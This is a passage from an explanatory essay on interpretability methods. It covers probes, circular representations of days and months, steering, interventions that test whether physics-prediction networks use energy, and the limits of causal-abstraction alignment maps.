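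This procedure can overcount dimensions. Suppose one activation is cos θ + m and another is m, where m is independent of the angle and has a variance of 1/8. The best probe for the cosine subtracts the second activation from the first and has an R² of 1. Removing that combination leaves their sum, cos θ + 2m, and a new probe on the sum still has an R² of 1/2, so the procedure counts two dimensions for one copy of the cosine.

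Removing two directions is always enough to prevent any linear probe from scoring above 0. One is the vector of each activation's covariance with cos θ, and the other is the equivalent vector for sin θ. Once both are removed, no activation correlates with either target. If a researcher instead removes the directions found by trained probes, the number of probes needed depends on how each probe's weights differ from those two vectors, and so on how the researcher trains the probes. At layer 8, Joseph and colleagues count 136 dimensions in one experiment and 50 in another, with nearly the same stopping rule.

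As Joseph and colleagues removed more directions, the score for direction of motion zigzagged downwards, while the score for speed did not. They think the zigzag reflects pairs of sine and cosine features, but each step removes both a sine direction and a cosine direction. Removing directions also can't improve an ideal linear probe, so the upward steps probably reflect imperfect training, as the probes had 1,024 inputs and only a few hundred videos to learn from.

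The same question arises with steering, which means changing activations to move the represented direction towards a target. Joseph and colleagues changed the layer 8 activations for videos so that their steering probes would read 90°, then checked the result with a separate probe trained on other videos. Without steering, this probe's reading was 82.9° from the target on average. The gap stayed above 50° when they steered with one to five probes, and fell to 11.9° with 20.

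For each starting direction, a single vector could have worked as well as the 20 probes. For example, to steer balls rolling at 0° towards 90°, one could add the average activation for 90° balls minus the average for 0° balls. Any linear probe that reads both groups correctly would then read 90° on average. The need for 20 probes therefore seems to come from steering along probe weights, not from the way the model stores direction. The experiment measures success only by another probe's reading, so it doesn't show that the model's own predictions would change.

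### Circles in arithmetic and language models

Researchers first studied circles like these in small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that such a network places its inputs on circles of a few different frequencies and adds the angles. In the set-up of *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), each number has its own input unit, so every pair of numbers is equally far apart in the input, and the network learns the circle during training.

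Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles inside language models. They fitted a linear probe to predict the cosine and sine of the angle from the five directions in which the activations varied most. A good fit is weak evidence on its own, because the average activations for seven days differ in at most six dimensions. If the five directions captured only differences between days, a linear fit would explain 5/6 of the variance on average, even if the days were placed on the circle in random order. Their plots are stronger evidence, because in many layers the circle appears in just the top two directions.

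In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted a helix to three language models' activations for ordinary numbers. The helix combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced the real activations with the fitted helix, it preserved much of the information that the models use to add.

More recently, Karkada and colleagues explained why circles arise, starting from how often words appear near each other in text. For two months, this frequency depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and February appear together about as often as June and July. A table of these frequencies stays the same if every month moves forward by one. In any table with this symmetry, the main patterns are pairs of waves around the year, a cosine and a sine. Word vectors keep the strongest patterns, and the slowest pair places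 the months on a circle. The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the season.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the argument to other symmetries. For example, frequencies that depend only on the angle between two stars produce the three-dimensional counterparts of these waves. Storan and colleagues also tested the circle of months against the appropriate control, in which the months were shuffled. The predicted positions matched the real word vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for the control.

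In modular addition, the explanation has to come from training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that several frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) traces the selection of waves to statistics of the training examples.

The symmetry argument probably also applies to the rolling ball. The eight directions are evenly spaced and equally common. If a layer distinguishes them, and the similarity between its activations for any two directions depends only on the angle between them, cosines and sines are among the main patterns in those activations. The ring would then reflect the symmetry of the videos, and an untrained network that separated the directions could also have a ring.

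A model can also contain a circle without using it for the calculation it seems suited to. GPT-2 has circles for days and months, but Engels and colleagues found that it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model that usually gets such questions right. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same units as for ordinary addition, and then converts 14 to February. A circle for the answer appears only several layers after the sum.

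Finally, a circle drawn through a few points may not represent any values between them. Engels and colleagues had reported that phrases such as "very late on Monday" move the activations towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured this shift in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the time of day moves a weekday by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are between 44° and 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", move it about as far. When they pushed activations steadily round the circle in an early layer, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

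The videos of the rolling ball have a similar gap, because their eight directions are 45° apart. A linear probe could learn the right cosine and sine for eight separate clusters of activations even if the activations for a ball rolling at 20° didn't fall between the neighboring clusters. Videos at intermediate angles would settle this. The real pendulum passes through every angle, so the small errors of the DySIB probes are better evidence of a continuous circle.

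## Changing the activations to test whether the network uses the quantity

An intervention can distinguish network B from network C, even though a probe gives the same result on both. For a mass at x = 0.6 with v = 0.8, the third activation, x² + v², is 1. If we change that activation to 4, network C outputs a greatest distance of 2 instead of 1. Network B still predicts the same next state, because every weight leading out of the activation is zero.

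The result for network C also helps show whether the network or the probe computed the energy. In an intervention, the network's later layers read the activation instead of the probe. If they respond correctly to a new value in one activation, then earlier layers must have done the squaring. The researcher has to measure the effect on an output that the network was trained to produce, rather than on the output of a second probe. The experiment that steered the direction of a rolling ball used a second probe, so it left open whether the model's own predictions would change.

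### Overwriting the energy of a pendulum

Liao and Cao applied this idea to energy. They fit a linear probe to a layer and take the direction û in which its prediction rises fastest, scaled to length 1. They then pick two states at random, s and a donor s*, and give the first the donor's value along that direction:

h′ = h(s) + û (û · h(s*) − û · h(s))

The part of the activations perpendicular to û stays unchanged. They run the rest of the network for one step and record how much a chosen number g, read from the output, changes. Over many pairs, they compute the correlation between the change in g and the difference in energy, E(s*) − E(s). A correlation near 1 means that the output follows the donor's energy, and they take one near 0 to mean that the network does not use it. As controls, they repeat the procedure with a random direction and a direction fitted to shuffled energies.

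They use two versions of g. The first is one coordinate of the predicted next state. The second is a quantity closely tied to energy, such as the largest angle the pendulum will reach.

| System | R² of linear probe | Correlation, next state | Correlation, energy readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Electrical circuit | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Orbit under gravity | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
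| Wave on a 32-point grid | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.97 |
| Fluid flow (Poseidon-B) | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

Liao and Cao trained the small networks in the first four rows themselves. Poseidon-B is a pretrained 158-million-parameter model of fluids and similar systems, and its row is for kinetic energy. Liao and Cao conclude that a network can represent energy almost perfectly without using it, and that the same direction starts to matter "the moment the training objective rewards the invariant".

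### What the energy readout measures

The second half of that conclusion depends on where the energy readout comes from. According to the paper's appendix, it comes from a head, a small extra output network trained to predict energy from the frozen activations. Training the head doesn't change the original network's weights or objective, so only the head has learned anything about energy. The head is therefore itself a probe, and the high correlation may only show that two probes on the same layer give similar outputs.

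The four ReLU units from the spring example reproduce both halves of the result, even though they are untrained. Their best linear probe is Ê = (|x| + |v|)/2 − 1/6, which weights all four activations equally, so the intervention raises Ê by 0.2 by adding 0.1 to each unit. A network that predicts the next state from these units computes x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and v in the same way, so the added amounts cancel and the predicted state doesn't change. A linear head trained to output energy from the same units has the same weights as the probe, so its output changes by exactly as much as Ê. The correlation between that change and the difference in true energy is √(15/16), or 0.97.

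Liao and Cao argue that the flip can't be a relabelling, because the activations, the direction and the intervention are identical in both tests and only the readout differs. But we would expect the same result if the flip described the readout. Some of the heads probably also computed nonlinear functions of the activations. The appendix reports a held-out R² of at least 0.99 for them, but the linear probe reached only 0.80 for orbits. If both used the same activations, a head limited to weighted sums could not have reached 0.99.

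The size of the effect is also uncertain. With a more conservative estimator, the pendulum's correlation falls from 0.97 to 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.28). In a separate series of pendulum networks, widening the hidden layer from 16 to 64 units lowered the correlation from 0.70 to 0.19, while the probe's R² stayed at 0.98. Liao and Cao think wider networks hold more copies of the energy, so overwriting one copy has less effect. Alternatively, the head and the probe may weight the activations differently when there are more of them.

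Parts of the appendix describe a different experiment, in which a separate network is trained from the start to output the energy-related target. A high correlation in such a network would be good evidence that it uses energy, as in network C. But its activations would differ from those of the next-state network, so the claim that the same representation changes from unused to used would no longer hold.

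### A zero correlation can hide real use

The result for next-state prediction has a weakness of its own. Suppose a network stores the spring's energy E and its phase ψ, the position of the mass in its cycle, and predicts

x′ = √(2E) cos(ψ + Δt)

This network uses energy. Replacing its energy with a donor's higher energy moves the predicted position further from the centre, so x′ increases if the mass is going to be on the right and decreases by the same amount if it is going to be on the left. When all phases are equally common, these changes cancel, and both the correlation between the change in x′ and the change in energy and the slope of the best-fit line are exactly zero. Liao and Cao also compare slopes with those for random directions, but that comparison would not reveal the effect either.

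They give a similar explanation of when the correlation vanishes, predicting a value near zero whenever the conserved quantity is a nonlinear function of the output coordinates with no linear part, as energy is in any system that swings symmetrically. A better readout would be the energy of the whole predicted state, (x′² + v′²)/2. It would change with the donor's energy in the network that stores energy and phase, and stay fixed in the network with four ReLU units.

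None of this makes it likely that the pendulum network used energy, since predicting the next state doesn't require it. But the published correlations are weaker evidence against the network using energy than they appear to be.

### The wave equation and a two-number layer

The paper's tables and text disagree about the wave equation. The tables give an R² of 0.99 for energy and a next-state correlation of 0.00. The text says twice that the network trained on next-state prediction reached an R² of only 0.13, and that 0.99 belongs to a separate network trained to output energy. If the text is right, the table row combines results from two networks, and the wave equation is not an example of a network that doesn't use energy even though a probe can read it, because a linear probe could hardly read energy from the next-state network.

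The lower figure is more plausible for a network that only carries the state forward. A pendulum's energy depends on two numbers, so a few dozen hidden units of almost any kind provide enough nonlinear functions to approximate it. The wave's energy is a sum of squares over many grid points, and a narrow layer can't provide all those squares by chance.

Liao and Cao's most informative result on whether the network or the probe computes energy is mentioned only briefly, in their appendix. They trained a pendulum network with a layer of only two numbers. That layer stored the state, and a linear probe for energy had an R² of about 0.003. This is a trained example of network A, and an MLP probe would very likely have scored near 1. The R² in the wider layer was 1.00, which suggests that the high score came from spare nonlinear units that a next-state predictor doesn't need. The paper's controls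 don't include an untrained network of the same width, which would show how many of those units depend on training.

### The charge of triviality

Liao and Cao anticipate the objection that their finding is obvious, because a network that receives the full state doesn't need energy and so doesn't use it. The first of their three replies is that the same direction goes from unused to used when only the objective changes. That reply fails if the change took place in the head.

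Their second reply is that a testable rule predicts the result. The total momentum of two masses is a weighted sum of the predicted velocities, so overwriting it shifts the output directly, and they report a value of −1.02. When they instead trained a head to output a nonlinear function of the same momentum, the value became +0.60. The rule is a useful warning that the test depends on the algebra of the readout, but it doesn't show that the network's own use of momentum changed. Also, −1.02 can't be a correlation, since correlations never go below −1, and elsewhere the paper gives −0.69 for what seems to be the same case.

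The third reply is the strongest. Liao and Cao trained twelve models on a task with a misleading shortcut. A linear probe recovered the relevant quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00, but on new data six of them failed, with an accuracy of 0.14, while the other six scored 1.00. The difference between the two correlations averaged −0.13 in the models that failed and +0.66 in the others. Across all twelve models, this difference had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy, although with two such distinct groups this amounts to little more than one comparison. The experiment shows that an intervention can distinguish models that have identical probe results. The task was artificial, and Liao and Cao name larger models as the next step.

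### Four criteria and a probe that bends the target

An earlier study avoided energy altogether and asked which method a network uses to predict a spring. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark set out four criteria for saying that a network uses a method with an intermediate quantity I:

- A probe can predict I from the activations.
- Networks that encode I better also perform better.
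- I explains most of the variance in some of the activations.
- Changing I in the activations changes the output as the method predicts.

They developed these on a simpler problem. A transformer sees pairs of numbers related by y = wx and has to predict the next y, so the natural intermediate is w. But the network might store some function of w instead, such as w². To allow for this, they introduced the Taylor probe, which looks for a polynomial

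a₁w + a₂w² + … + aₙwⁿ

that equals a weighted sum of the activations. An MLP probe applies its nonlinear functions to the activations, whereas a Taylor probe applies them to the target.

For energy, a Taylor probe scores 0 on network A, because x and v are uncorrelated with every power of E when the states are spread evenly around zero. It can score close to 1 on the layer with two dials driven by the energy, since about a dozen powers of E can reproduce cos 6πE. A linear probe does badly on both layers and an MLP probe does well on both, so only the Taylor probe distinguishes the network that never computed energy from the one that stores it in a curved code. It still scores high on the four untrained units, so it needs an untrained baseline like any other probe.

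For the third criterion, Kantamneni and colleagues used a reverse probe, which predicts the activations from w and w². If the probe explains most of the activations' variance, part of the network seems to be devoted to w. They call this weak causal evidence, and propose that it occurs if and only if the network uses the method. Network B is a counterexample, because energy fully explains its third activation but nothing in the network uses that activation.

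Researchers can also use a reverse probe to intervene. They choose a new value of w, use the probe to generate matching activations, insert these into the network and infer from its output which w it is now using. With a target of 0.5, this succeeded in four of 25 transformers, partly succeeded in five and failed in 16. In two of the partial successes, both 0.5 and −0.5 appeared, as expected if those networks store w², which doesn't preserve the sign of w.

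They then trained 25 transformers on springs without friction. Each sequence had its own frequency and time step, so the network had to infer from earlier positions and velocities how to get from one state to the next. Kantamneni and colleagues compared three numerical methods. Linear multistep methods combine several past states, a Taylor expansion adds up successive time derivatives, and the matrix exponential multiplies the current state by a table of four coefficients. For a spring with unit mass and stiffness, those four are the cosines and sines in the exact formula for x′ and v′. The first two columns give the best R² for each method's intermediate:

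| Method | Probe, activations to intermediate | Reverse probe | Interventions that beat guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | 0.66 | 0.42 | 11 of 25 |
| Taylor expansion | 0.67 | 0.53 | 11 of 25 |
| Matrix exponential | 0.84 | 0.78 | 18 of 25 |

These interventions replaced a layer's activations with the reverse probe's reconstruction and tested whether the transformer could still predict the spring's motion. With the matrix exponential, the predictions beat a guess of the mean, which is a low bar, but their errors were also about ten times smaller than with the other methods. Changing the time step inside the reconstruction shifted the predictions accordingly.

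The other two methods may score fairly well because their intermediates, like the matrix exponential, are functions of the frequency and time step. Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, and probes for the other two intermediates scored about as well on these as on the real transformers' activations. A probe for energy can likewise score high by computing it from position x and velocity v. The method that these transformers appear to use involves only weighted sums of x and v, not energy.

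The evidence was much weaker with friction. The best probe score for the matrix exponential fell to 0.54, and all three methods together explained less than a quarter of the variance in the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that they had not thought of the method the transformers used.

### Nonlinear maps can match a network to almost any algorithm

All these interventions changed activations through linear maps. If a network stored energy in a curved form, as the dials do, a researcher might want a nonlinear map between activations and physical quantities. But a nonlinear map has the same problem as an MLP probe, because it could compute the quantity itself instead of reading it from the network.

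Network A's layer holds x + v and x − v, and the network predicts the next state with weighted sums of them. An invertible map can turn these two numbers into the energy E and the phase ψ, as long as the mass isn't at rest in the centre. If we replace E with the energy of another state, map back to activations and let the network finish, the predicted state has the other state's energy and the original phase advanced by Δt. An algorithm that computes the energy, advances the phase and converts back to position and velocity would give exactly the same result for every swap. But network A never squares anything, because the map does the squaring when it computes E and takes the square root when it converts back to activations.

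The same reasoning applies to Bao's correction of energy drift, which can improve a network that does not itself represent energy. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues more generally that exact agreement between two models under interventions does not necessarily reveal where the simpler model's variables are represented in the more complex one.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. They studied causal abstraction, a framework in which a network counts as implementing an algorithm if swapping variables in the algorithm and swapping the matching parts of the network always lead to the same output. Researchers find the matching parts with an alignment map, an invertible function from a layer's activations to new coordinates. If the map can be any invertible function, the theorem matches any algorithm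 to any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one by one.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network already gives the right answers to the task.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. Since the inputs are countable, the map can give each activation vector a unique number in every new coordinate, so each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. A swap then produces a combination of coordinates that no real input would produce. Since the map can send that combination to any unused activation vector, the proof uses one that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires.

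The first assumption fails for an idealised spring because position and velocity are continuous. Sutter and colleagues concede that the assumption doesn't hold for all networks. The theorem is also limited to outputs chosen from a list, such as words, rather than predicted positions. But we can write down network A's map, so we don't need the theorem for it.

Their experiments suggest that the problem doesn't depend on the exact assumptions. In one task, with continuous inputs, the network received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With a flexible nonlinear map, more than 80% of swaps in an untrained network gave the answer that the algorithm required. In another task, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The nonlinear map reached 100%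 on models with random weights, which can't do the task. However, a perfect map can exist without anyone being able to train it. For one algorithm, success stayed around 50% with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear map was still too small.

### Replies, and a problem with linear maps

Testing on new cases should expose a map that is only a lookup table. Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, and the success rate dropped sharply. They conclude that generalisation should play a central part in such analyses. This test is a good defence against memorised maps, but it doesn't rule out the map from network A's activations to energy and phase, which is a short formula that holds for every state. An MLP probe for energy likewise generalises because the energy formula is simple.

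Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the language models, the success of linear maps rose roughly with the model's own performance during training, while the most flexible map was near-perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this restriction intuitively appealing but say they can't justify it formally, and a linear map would miss any quantity that a network stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, though some small recurrent networks do.

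Linear maps have since turned out to have their own false positives. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that varies with a quantity and another that affects the output. Network B makes this easy to see. Call its activations a = x + v, b = x − v and e = x² + v², and use the new coordinates

e, a − ke, b

where k is any nonzero number. This map is linear and invertible. If a researcher replaces the first coordinate with a donor's value and keeps the other two, a has to change by k times the change in e. The predicted position then shifts in proportion to the energy difference, with a correlation of 1 or −1 for almost any time step. So the intervention appears to show that energy pushes the mass to one side, in a network where energy has no effect on anything. Liao and Cao's procedure gives less room for this,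 because it reads and writes along the same direction and doesn't choose that direction for its effect on the output.

The same thing happens in real language models. In one experiment, a map let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have. In another, researchers looked for the "carry one" step in Llama-3.1-8B's two-digit addition. Swapping their candidate variable changed sums by ten, as a carry should, but the model was almost as accurate without it. Deleting the two dimensions that contained the variable lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average.

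*Parasite Features* recounts a dispute over whether interventions of this kind are always misleading. Makelov and colleagues warned against directions that rely on parts of the activations with no effect on the output, and Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable can partly overlap with such parts. Deletion is a useful second test because it doesn't depend on who is right. When Jain and Wu deleted the directions for position in a video model, the error rose far more than when they deleted random directions. Nobody appears to have reported both tests for energy with an untrained copy for comparison. A small effect from deletion wouldn't be conclusive, since other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for the missing one.
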